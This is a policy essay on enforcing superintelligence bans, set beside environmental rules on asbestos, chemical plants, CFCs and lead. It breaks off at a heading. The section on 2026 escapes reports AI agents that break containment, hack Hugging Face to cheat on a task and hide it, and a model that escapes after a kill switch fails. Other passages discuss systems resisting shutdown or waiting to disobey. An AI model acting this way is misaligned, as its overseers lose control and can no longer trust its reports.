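Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley to build a dam. The dam would earn $10 million in its first decade and $50 million in its second. There is a 40% chance that a plant in the valley is worth $100 million as a medicine, and botanists will know in ten years whether it is. Flooding the valley would wipe out the plant.

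| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | $10 million + $50 million = $60 million |
| Never build | 40% × $100 million = $40 million |
| Wait ten years, then decide | 40% × $100 million + 60% × $50 million = $70 million |

An official who compared only the first two choices would build the dam. Waiting means giving up $10 million, but it is better than either choice because the plant cannot be recovered once the valley is under water, while the government can still build the dam later if the plant turns out to be worthless.

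The same argument supports delaying superintelligence. A government can lift a ban later, but it may be unable to reverse a decision to allow superintelligence. Even the proposed bans with no expiry date could be lifted, since legislatures can repeal their own laws.

The strongest objection is that delay can also do irreversible harm, to people who die waiting for a cure. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from its first day, a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points would save more people alive today than it lost. A ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 7.5 points.

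Whether it would do so depends on what researchers learned in the meantime. In the dam example, a government that waited but learned nothing would eventually build the dam anyway, having lost $10 million. Waiting is also useless if somebody else floods the valley. A national ban that left foreign developers free to continue might lose most of its benefit, so both bills would also direct their governments to seek international agreements.

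### Destroying a finished system

Sanders and Casar wrote in their outline that the new American agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence" and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. The outline gives no procedure for the destruction. A company that violated the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving it.

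ControlAI's draft is much more detailed. When a court convicts a developer, it must order the forfeiture of everything relevant that was used to make the system or resulted from the work, including partly trained models, source code, hardware, research records and every copy or backup. It must then order these items destroyed, except any that investigators still need.

A company would also face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Anyone who continues a forbidden activity commits the offence again each day, and the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. A company with a turnover of £36.5 billion a year takes in £100 million a day, so the daily fine could reach £5 million, or about £1.8 billion over a year. If the company expected superintelligence to multiply its revenue, it might treat the fines as a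 business expense. A start-up with no revenue would owe at most £18 million and no daily fine, though its directors could still go to prison.

The Clean Air Act also lets EPA seek a penalty for each day of a violation. This makes sense for a power plant because each extra day adds a similar amount of harm, and the operator can stop at any time. With superintelligence, more harm could occur on the first day than on all later days combined, or the developer could lose the ability to stop.

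Forfeiture requires a conviction, and a serious criminal trial can take months or years, but the draft also gives the home secretary faster powers. A suspension notice orders a person to stop an activity or stop using particular equipment. An emergency direction can last up to six months and is renewable. The home secretary could issue one even to a company that had broken no rule, if its system was approaching a dangerous level of ability. Either order could work well on a system that people still controlled.

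A destruction order also assumes that officials could find every copy, that every copy would be somewhere British courts have power, and that officials could carry out the order even if the system resisted. In a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons, Alex Sobel, the MP who introduced the bill, described superintelligence as capable of "replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down". The draft defines the forbidden system by its ability to defeat bodies such as the police, who would presumably have to enforce the court's order.

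Copying would be easy, too. The weights of an AI model, the numbers it learns in training, are a large file. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and could be sent to another country in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A government that destroyed 99 out of 100 copies of a superintelligence might have achieved nothing, whereas Volkswagen could miss 15% of its cars and still meet its target.

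Destroying the system would not remove the know-how either. The engineers would still remember how they built it, and if the main idea was simple, a few of them could repeat the work elsewhere.

The clauses would still have some use. A system able to defeat the police might obey its developers and let them delete it. Forfeiture would also work on unfinished models, and it would stop a convicted company from profiting from what it had built. ControlAI's draft would also make the government prepare plans for the armed forces and for keeping essential services running if somebody built a superintelligence, and rehearse them at least every six months.

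### Two escapes in 2026

Supporters of more ordinary regulation can point out that AI companies have already lost control of systems and regained it. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find answers for a task. They also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions.

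According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), OpenAI responded in August by pausing some frontier training and moving resources into safety. On 20 September, a different research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

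In November, OpenAI described new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet anyway. A central system can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

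Performance standards improve in much the same way, as people notice and correct failures. The incidents also had political effects, since Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced his bill. If superintelligence arrives only after many such failures, governments and companies may have time to correct their mistakes.

However, the second escape came less than five weeks after OpenAI announced its response to the first. Repairing the weakness it had found did not protect the company from another it had missed. Neither model was superintelligent, so the incidents are better evidence about how companies respond than about whether people could stop a much stronger system.

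The 35-second halt is much better than a kill switch that fails. In the copying example, 35 seconds is long enough to send about 44 gigabytes, or 2% of the model. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order. If nobody noticed the transfer for half an hour, the whole file would have been copied, and stopping OpenAI's job would not stop a copy on someone else's computers.

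### Making companies pay for near misses

Nobody could collect compensation after the worst catastrophes, so Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to deter them by making AI companies pay for lesser incidents. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes doing this through tort law, under which people sue for harm that others have caused them. When an AI system did harm that a court could compensate, the company would pay the victim ordinary damages and would also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, calls such incidents "nearly catastrophic".

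Weil was still developing the idea in 2026. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which he would combine it with strict liability, under which companies pay for harm even if they were not careless. He would also require more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

A simplified version of his proposal works like the rule for fines. Punitive damages should equal the expected harm from a catastrophe divided by the chance that a lesser incident will bring the company to court first. The table assumes this chance is 10% and that the catastrophe would do $8,000 trillion of harm.

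| Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm | Punitive damages after a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| 1 in 80,000 | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $800 billion | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $80 trillion | $800 trillion |

A company worth $1 trillion could pay the damages in the first two rows but not in the last two. Even if a near miss were certain to come first, the company could pay in full only for risks of up to 1 in 8,000. Weil's method therefore raises the level of risk at which insolvency becomes a problem, but does not remove the problem. People who want to ban superintelligence usually have much higher risks than that in mind.

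The damages could be useful without covering the whole risk. A 10% chance of losing a trillion-dollar company is an expected loss of $100 billion, which would justify a great deal of spending on safety. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that lawsuits should not be treated as a stopgap until regulation arrives, because liability directly addresses the main problem with frontier AI. Shavell's first factor supports his case, since developers know their systems better than officials do and liability would give them a reason to use that knowledge.

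But American courts might not allow damages this large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much larger than nine times the victim's compensatory damages would be constitutional. If a near miss did $50 million of damage, the $80 billion in the first row would be 1,600 times that. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* raises the same constitutional problem. It also argues that courts may struggle to identify lesser harms that correlate with catastrophic risk, and that the damages would give companies only a noisy signal about what to fix.

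That paper argues it would be better for the government to insure AI companies against catastrophe and charge each one according to its risk. The government would collect the money in advance, so payment would not depend on a near miss or on a court surviving the catastrophe. But the government would have to know each company's risk fairly accurately to set the charge, and nobody can yet measure that risk.

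In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Weil accepts the most important limit on his proposal, which is that among large incidents it can deter "only [...] those that are associated with small incidents that are more likely". If a system behaved well until it could take control, there would be no near miss to sue over.

Large damages would also give companies a reason to hide near misses, or to prevent embarrassing incidents without reducing the underlying danger. Weil wants damages to depend heavily on how closely a harm is tied to the catastrophic risk, so that companies would save the most money by reducing both the harm and the risk. That could discourage superficial fixes, but it would not stop companies from hiding near misses.

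The British draft takes nearly the opposite approach. It would create a self-reporting scheme so that people who had taken the required precautions could report accidental results without fear of prosecution. Similarly, American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations. Such schemes give officials more information but weaken the punishment. For a danger that nobody understands well, the information is probably worth more, at least when the incident was a genuine accident.

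### How late is too late?

A government can correct a violation most easily before the forbidden system is finished. Officials can stop a training run, delete the partly trained model and prosecute the people responsible, and courts will still exist to try them. Officials can respond in the same way to the precursor offences in both bills, which cover systems and research short of superintelligence.

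Developers might still be able to correct a violation by turning the finished system off, if it ran in one data centre, nobody had copied it and it obeyed them. But officials would be relying on the system's obedience, and they would have trouble telling an obedient system from one that was waiting for a better opportunity to disobey.

A violation is much harder to correct once copies of the model are outside the developer's control, even if the AI doesn't resist. If a developer published a model's weights on the internet, thousands of people could download them in a day, and no court could get them all back. People might contain the damage from a weak model by patching the computers it could attack. But if a superintelligent system made the copies itself, and the bans' drafters are right about what it could do, nobody could stop it, compensate its victims or punish its developers.

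## What does environmental law do when an emissions limit will not work?

Environmental regulators have often abandoned emissions limits, or never tried them, when they could not measure a release or undo its damage. Instead they have regulated what happens before the release, such as how a crew works, how much of a chemical a plant stores or what a refinery puts in its fuel.

### Asbestos and the demolition crew

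Builders once used asbestos, a mineral fibre, for insulation and fireproofing. Breathing it in causes cancer, and demolishing an old building can release it. The dust blows off pipes, beams and rubble in every direction, so there is no smokestack where an instrument could measure it.

In 1971, EPA proposed to forbid all visible asbestos emissions during demolition. By 1973, it had concluded that crews could hardly do the work without raising some visible dust, so the limit would have stopped many repairs and demolitions. EPA instead regulated how crews worked. They had to wet and remove any crumbly asbestos around a building's boilers, pipes and beams before wrecking its load-bearing parts.

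Federal prosecutors charged Adamo Wrecking, which had demolished a building in Detroit, with ignoring these instructions. The Clean Air Act of 1970 made it a crime to violate an "emission standard", and the company argued that instructions about wetting did not count as one. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed, five to four, in *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978). Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that the act required EPA to set each standard at a "level" that protected health, which implied a quantity. EPA could not turn work instructions into an emission standard by calling them one. The violation also carried the act's harshest criminal liability, so he resolved any doubt in the defendant's favour.

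In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that asbestos emissions could not be measured in numbers, so a law that required EPA to regulate them but allowed only numerical limits "commanded an impossible task".

Congress had already responded to the problem in August 1977, five months before the judgment, by allowing EPA to set a "design, equipment, work practice, or operational standard" where an emission standard was not feasible. The Senate committee still strongly preferred numerical limits and expected exceptions only "in a very few limited cases". But as Stevens pointed out, Congress had not changed the clause on enforcement, so even properly issued work rules might be unenforceable. Congress closed that gap later in 1978. The U.S. Code's general definition of an emission standard now includes work-practice rules, a reading the Court had refused to let EPA adopt by itself.

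The exception is now in section 112(h) of the Clean Air Act for hazardous pollutants and in section 111(h) for new plants. EPA can use it if nobody can route the pollutant through a stack or similar outlet, or if measuring the pollutant is impracticable for technical and economic reasons. A firm may use a different method if it shows that the method cuts emissions as much. EPA must return to a numerical limit once one becomes feasible.

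EPA reissued many of the asbestos requirements in 1978 and the rest in 1984, in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants; Amendments to Asbestos Standard*. Crews have to keep the asbestos wet until they bag it, and they may not drop or throw it. If they remove it more than 50 feet above the ground, they generally have to bring it down in dust-tight chutes or containers. The rule also forbids builders to install certain kinds of asbestos insulation, which prevents the same hazard in future buildings.

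Inspectors can enforce the wetting rule because they can see whether rubble is wet. It is much harder to show how much asbestos the rule keeps out of the air, because nobody could measure the emissions. One commenter on the 1984 rule said that wetting can cut dust levels tenfold, and objected to the exemptions for freezing weather and for buildings in danger of collapse. EPA kept both exemptions pending a later review. A crew can therefore comply fully with the rule and still expose the neighbours to dangerous dust.

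If the department that the American bill would create could not measure superintelligence and wrote rules on how to train models instead, a developer facing prison could raise Adamo's defence. Congress could rule out that defence by clearly authorising such rules.

### Chemicals that could escape all at once

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. An emissions limit could not have prevented this, because a plant can emit almost no gas for years and then leak a lethal amount in one night.

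*Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry* (Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues, 2003) traces the American rules on chemical accidents to the Bhopal disaster. Congress added them to the Clean Air Act in 1990 as section 112(r). They apply to any facility that has more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical in one process. EPA (1994) listed 77 toxic substances, with thresholds from 500 to 20,000 pounds, and 63 flammable ones, with a threshold of 10,000 pounds. The Code of Federal Regulations' *List of substances* sets the threshold at 2,500 pounds for chlorine and 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia, a common refrigerant and fertiliser.

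A company may store a hundred times the threshold quantity if it takes on the duties that come with exceeding the threshold. Chlorine often comes in 2,000-pound cylinders, so a waterworks can stay below the threshold with one cylinder but exceeds it with two in the same process. A manager who keeps only one to avoid the paperwork also makes the worst possible accident smaller, whereas Volkswagen avoided the rules in a way that left the pollution in place.

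Each covered facility has to write a risk management plan. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet*, the plan identifies what an accident could do, what the company is doing to prevent one and how it would respond. The owner has to work out how far the chemical could spread in the worst case. For a toxic gas, that means assuming the largest vessel empties in ten minutes while the wind is too weak to disperse the cloud.

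Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026), filed by a group of environmental and health organisations, says that in the worst case a refinery in Philadelphia could have released 143,262 pounds of hydrogen fluoride, a very toxic gas, at about 14,300 pounds a minute. The cloud could have travelled more than seven miles and affected over a million people. In June 2019 a corroded pipe burst there and set off a series of explosions. A little over 5,000 pounds escaped, less than 4% of the worst case, and a favourable wind spared the surrounding neighbourhood, according to Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*.

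The owner could make this estimate without knowing how likely an accident was. The owner needed to know only how much the tank held, how the gas behaves in air and what dose harms people. Ten minutes of exposure to hydrogen fluoride at 170 parts per million can kill or seriously injure someone.

The worst case also affects how much a company has to do. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to change the rules, describes three levels of requirements. The lightest applies where the cloud could not reach places such as schools and hospitals, and where no accident in the past five years has had effects outside the site. Other facilities need a full hazard assessment, a prevention programme and an emergency programme, so the rule is mostly management-based. Section 112(r) also imposes a general duty to identify hazards, keep the facility safe and limit the effects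 of any release. This duty covers extremely hazardous substances in any quantity, so it applies even to the waterworks with one cylinder.

### Do the accident rules work?

Accidents have probably become less common under these rules, but it is hard to tell by how much or why. EPA's *Accident Epidemiology* summarises work with the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School on about 10,000 facilities that the rules had covered from the start. Accidents at these facilities became less frequent over a decade, even though the economy was growing and the facilities were becoming more hazardous.

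EPA's 2026 proposal reports that accidents fell further, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Earthjustice disputes this, citing a newer version of EPA's database from April 2026.

| Year | Accidents in EPA's analysis | Accidents in the April 2026 database |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 147 | 204 |
| 2017 | 111 | 152 |
| 2019 | 119 | 160 |
| 2021 | 86 | 120 |
| 2023 | 81 | 123 |

The counts differ partly because many companies report past accidents only when they update their plans, which they must do every five years, so some accidents since 2021 may still be missing. Earthjustice's figures imply that accidents fell by a third between 2011–2013 and 2017–2019, from about 230 a year to 155, and reporting should be complete for both periods. The number of facilities also declined, but by far too little to explain this. Earthjustice nevertheless concludes that the number of accidents has stayed about level,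 at an average of 182 a year in both 2011–2020 and 2004–2025.

Other records, however, show a recent rise in serious chemical accidents. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates them, counted 83 in 2021 and 131 in 2025, according to an analysis by the non-profit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, reported by Inside Climate News. The trade magazine PCI cautions that the board's data do not identify a cause. Companies have had to report to the board only since 2020, so some of the rise may come from better reporting.

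None of these counts includes a comparison group of similar plants not subject to the rules. They also provide little information about catastrophes. The Wharton researchers found that a few very large accidents, such as the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, largely determined the average severity. The United States has had no accident on Bhopal's scale since 1990, but it had none in the decades before either.

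The lack of proof has made the rules politically unstable. EPA tightened them in 2017, repealed most of the additions in 2019 and tightened them again in 2024. The 2024 changes would have made some refineries and chemical plants study safer technology and adopt at least one practical safeguard, and they required independent audits after an accident. In February 2026, EPA proposed to repeal or weaken most of these changes. The proposal would require the study only for new processes, and would either end mandatory independent audits or require them only after two accidents in five years. EPA estimates that this would save companies about $235 million to $242 million a year. A spokesperson told Inside Climate News that the agency aimed to finish the rule in late 2026.

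EPA's main argument is that no specific data show the extra requirements prevent accidents. But most of the 2024 requirements do not take effect until May 2027, so they cannot have produced any data yet. New Jersey has had similar rules on safer technology for years, but EPA earlier concluded that it could learn little from them because the industries concerned had only zero to two accidents a year.

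When accidents are rare, a regulator could wait decades for clear evidence of whether a rule works. If a state averages one accident a year, it should expect five in five years, or two or three if a new rule halves the risk. But even without the rule, it would have two or fewer by chance in about one five-year period in eight.

### Gases that stay in the air for decades

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart. This frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years on average and CFC-12 for about 100, and nobody can remove them.

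Correction after the fact was therefore impossible, and limits on each source would also have been impractical. CFCs leak from hundreds of millions of appliances, often decades after a factory made them. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, instead limits how much each country may produce and consume. It does not count what users do with the gas. It calculates consumption as:

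consumption = production + imports − exports

Production excludes whatever a country destroys or uses to make other chemicals. Each gas is weighted by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11, so a tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11, destroys 50 and turns 100 into other chemicals. Its production is 850 tonnes. If it also imports 200 tonnes of CFC-113, which count as 160, and exports 100 tonnes of CFC-11, its consumption is 850 + 160 − 100 = 910 tonnes.

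Customs officers and a few chemical companies can supply all these figures. Since 1993, a country has not been able to subtract exports to countries outside the treaty, which gave nonmembers a reason to join.

The original treaty would only have halved CFC production and consumption in richer countries by the end of the 1990s. As the science became clearer and substitutes appeared, governments agreed to end CFC production for nearly all uses, by 1996 in richer countries and by 2010 in developing ones. The treaty is one of the most successful environmental treaties, and countries have now phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. In a 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica, some eighty years after the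 treaty was signed.

Governments still had to catch cheats. Scientists can estimate the world's emissions of CFC-11 from the amount already in the air, because they know roughly how fast the gas breaks down:

emissions = amount that breaks down − fall in the total

In round numbers, if the air holds 5 million tonnes and a fiftieth of that breaks down each year, the total should fall by 100,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 45,000, somebody must have released 55,000.

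Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that the fall in CFC-11 had slowed by about half since 2012. They estimated that emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, higher in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the increase, and the pattern of the measurements suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and several admitted using the banned gas.

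In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. Stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions, and the researchers ran weather models backwards to find where the air had come from. They concluded that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, which was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase, and that the extra emissions came mainly from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China stepped up its inspections, and by 2019 world emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

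The treaty regulates production, but measuring the gas in the air still helps reveal violations. Companies evaded the production ban for several years without their government stopping them, and a few instruments on islands and mountains detected the violations because gas from a secret factory mixes into the shared atmosphere. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace, so a regulator would have to look for it in other ways.

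### Lead in petrol

From the 1920s, oil companies added a lead compound to petrol to make engines run smoothly. The lead came out in the exhaust and was especially harmful to children's brains. Researchers have found effects at ever lower doses, and the World Health Organization recognises no safe level of lead in the blood. Regulators could not have set a harmless limit for each car's exhaust.

Regulators can still set emissions limits when a pollutant has no known safe level. The Clean Air Act of 1970 told EPA to limit hazardous pollutants with "an ample margin of safety". This was hard to apply to vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, because no level of exposure seemed safe but zero emissions would have closed whole industries. In 1990 Congress told EPA to start instead by basing its limits on what the best-performing plants achieve. Chemical plants still have emissions limits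 for many pollutants of this kind.

Regulators had a better solution for lead because they could remove it from petrol. In 1973 EPA began to limit the amount of lead refiners could add. Oil and chemical companies sued, arguing that the agency had not proved that lead from petrol was harming anyone. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the rule, holding that EPA could act on a significant risk of harm without proof of actual harm. Supporters of a superintelligence ban make a similar argument, although EPA already had a great deal of evidence that lead was poisonous.

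In 1985 EPA cut the limit on lead in leaded petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 gram, effective at the start of 1986. This was certain to reduce lead from exhausts, because an engine cannot emit lead that was never in its fuel. EPA could check the fuel at a few hundred refineries instead of testing more than 100 million vehicles. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it in 2021. Small piston-engine aircraft still use leaded fuel.

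The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre, between surveys in 1976–1980 and 1988–1991. Food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans in those years, so the reduction of lead in petrol does not account for the whole decline. But during the first survey, blood lead rose and fell with the amount of lead in petrol, which is strong evidence that reducing it caused most of the decline.

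### Control moves upstream

In all four cases regulators now act at an earlier point than the release itself.

| Harm | Where an emissions limit would apply | Where regulators act instead |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos dust | The air leaving a demolition site | How the crew handles insulation, and what builders may install |
| A toxic gas cloud | The leak | The quantity in the tank, and the company's safety programme |
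| Ozone loss | Leaks from fridges, foam and spray cans | Chemical factories and customs posts |
| Lead poisoning | Vehicle exhausts | Refineries |

The rules also shift from regulating results to regulating materials and conduct. That makes them easier to enforce, because an inspector can check a tank or a customs record before anybody is hurt. But such a rule protects people only as well as the material or conduct predicts the harm. The link is strongest for lead, where less in the fuel means less in the air, and weakest for the chemical accident rules, since a company can have an excellent safety plan and still have a corroded pipe. The two clearest successes, CFCs and lead, came from removing the substance, and both depended on substitutes that let people keep their refrigerators and cars.

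Proposals to cap computing power for AI training would likewise restrict something developers need to build a superintelligence, so that nobody would have to measure the superintelligence itself.

The comparison has a serious weakness, however. In each environmental case, people already knew which substance did the harm, whether asbestos, methyl isocyanate or CFC-11, and a chemist could identify it in a sample. Regulators also knew what it did, from sick workers, dead neighbours or laboratory chemistry. Superintelligence has no known ingredient that could be banned in the same way. Inspectors can count computer chips, but the same chips also run weather forecasts and medical research, and the same number of them may produce a weak system or a strong one, depending on the training method. Anyone drafting a ban would have to choose what to restrict before anyone knows which ingredient, if any,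 makes a system superintelligent.

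## Do limits on computing power and precursor abilities solve the problem?

MIRI's draft treaty and ControlAI's British bill both forbid superintelligence, but most of their clauses cover its precursors. MIRI's treaty mainly restricts training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. ControlAI's bill provides for monitoring computing power and restricts dangerous abilities and the automation of AI research. If such rules work, officials would have something to measure, a safety margin and time to correct a violation.

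### MIRI's limits

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence in the treaty's legal text as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so they add that any unauthorised AI development over the treaty's training limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. A government would only have to show that somebody had crossed a limit.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
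|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping AI chips together | Computing power above that of 16 H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI work, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the last rule would affect few hobbyists. Before a run in the middle band, the developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list.

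The limits on chips and training support each other. A small hidden cluster of sixteen H100s, working at half their top speed, could reach the middle band (10^22 operations) in about a week but would need two years to reach the forbidden one (10^24).

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but they chose computing power as "an available proxy" because nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it. They also want to stop developers before a dangerous model exists. Otherwise, governments would have to control how people run the model as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

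This makes a violation much easier to correct. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have used twice the legal limit but less computing power than DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so officials could delete the model safely.

### Counting operations

Training compute is far easier to measure than capability. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the A100, an older Nvidia chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. That is about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A developer can multiply this by the number of chips to estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model.

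There is still no standard way to count the computing power used to train a model. Chips can do less precise arithmetic faster, so MIRI's draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones. A recital in the EU's AI Act counts the computing power used for this, but MIRI's definition of a training run, as worded, does not. Heim and Koessler thought the details mattered little when the computing power used to train leading models was growing fourfold a year.

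They also advised counting only the computing power used in pretraining, because later training typically added about 1% to the total and at most 14% in the cases they knew of. But OpenAI's o3 scored well above GPT-4.5 because of what it learned after pretraining, so that advice is now outdated. MIRI's draft sensibly counts both stages.

Outsiders mostly have to guess how much computing power a model took. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic's Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's overall supply of computing power. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the companies know the real figures and could publish them right away.

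### The same computing power buys more each year

Limits on sulphur in fuel work because a kilogram of sulphur always burns to about two kilograms of sulphur dioxide. The computing power needed to train a model of a given capability, by contrast, falls each year as researchers find better training methods and better data.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. Ho and colleagues, who put AI benchmarks on a single scale, later estimated about sixfold. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years:

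- a cap of 10^24 FLOP allows what took 10^24 × g^t at the start
- a cap that holds capability constant has to fall to 10^24 ÷ g^t

| After three years | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| What 10^24 FLOP can do, in today's terms | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Cap that would hold capability constant | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| Time for 16 H100s to reach that lower cap | 27 days | 3.4 days |

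If the computing power needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, then after three years a developer could match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today without entering the monitored band, which starts at 10^22. Regulators would also have to lower that threshold and the limit on chips. To ensure that a hidden cluster would need two years to reach the forbidden level, they would by then have to cut the chip limit from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one at threefold a year, or at sixfold to 0.07, roughly the power of a good gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

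Suppose a law limited fuel to 1% sulphur, and the damage done by each ton of sulphur tripled every year. To hold the total damage constant, the limit would have to fall to 0.33% after one year and 0.037% after three. If the damage per ton grew sixfold each year instead, the limit would have to fall to 0.0046% after three years. Even perfect measurements of sulphur content would not help in deciding how far to lower the limit.

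MIRI's draft allows for this. Its technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. But progress doesn't come at a steady rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who lowered the cap by two-thirds every January would have left it too high after the transformer appeared.

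The cap is already out of date by its drafters' own reasoning. They set it for the methods of August 2025. If methods have become three to six times more efficient per year since then, 10^24 FLOP would now achieve what took between 4 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP sixteen months ago. DeepSeek-R1, which the drafters gave as an example of a model above the cap, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Would a low cap drift more slowly?

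The yearly rate may be lower for small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If a treaty kept everyone at 10^24 or below, developers would miss some of the benefit of such methods.

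A small-scale experiment is consistent with this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of published methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, which is a little under twofold a year. At that rate, a cap on computing power would become 100 times weaker in about seven years, compared with just over four years at threefold a year and about two and a half at sixfold.

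But the experiment used runs 100,000 times smaller than MIRI's cap and left out reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about the rate at 10^24. It is better evidence about what a research ban would have to cover. If most of the gain comes from data, banning only new algorithms would not stop most of the drift.

MIRI's draft restricts research because a cap on computing power cannot hold for long without such limits. The limits cover work that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, and the methods that need approval include selecting and generating training data. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 people, few enough that governments could follow many of them.

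The treaty's research rule lacks much of the precision that made computing power attractive to regulate. Inspectors can count chips, but somebody has to judge whether a paper on data filtering "would materially advance toward ASI", and reasonable experts would disagree. The drafters also admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could be hard to find. Yet the cap on computing power can be exact only because this vaguer rule is supposed to keep the cap's meaning fixed.

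### Anthropic's figure

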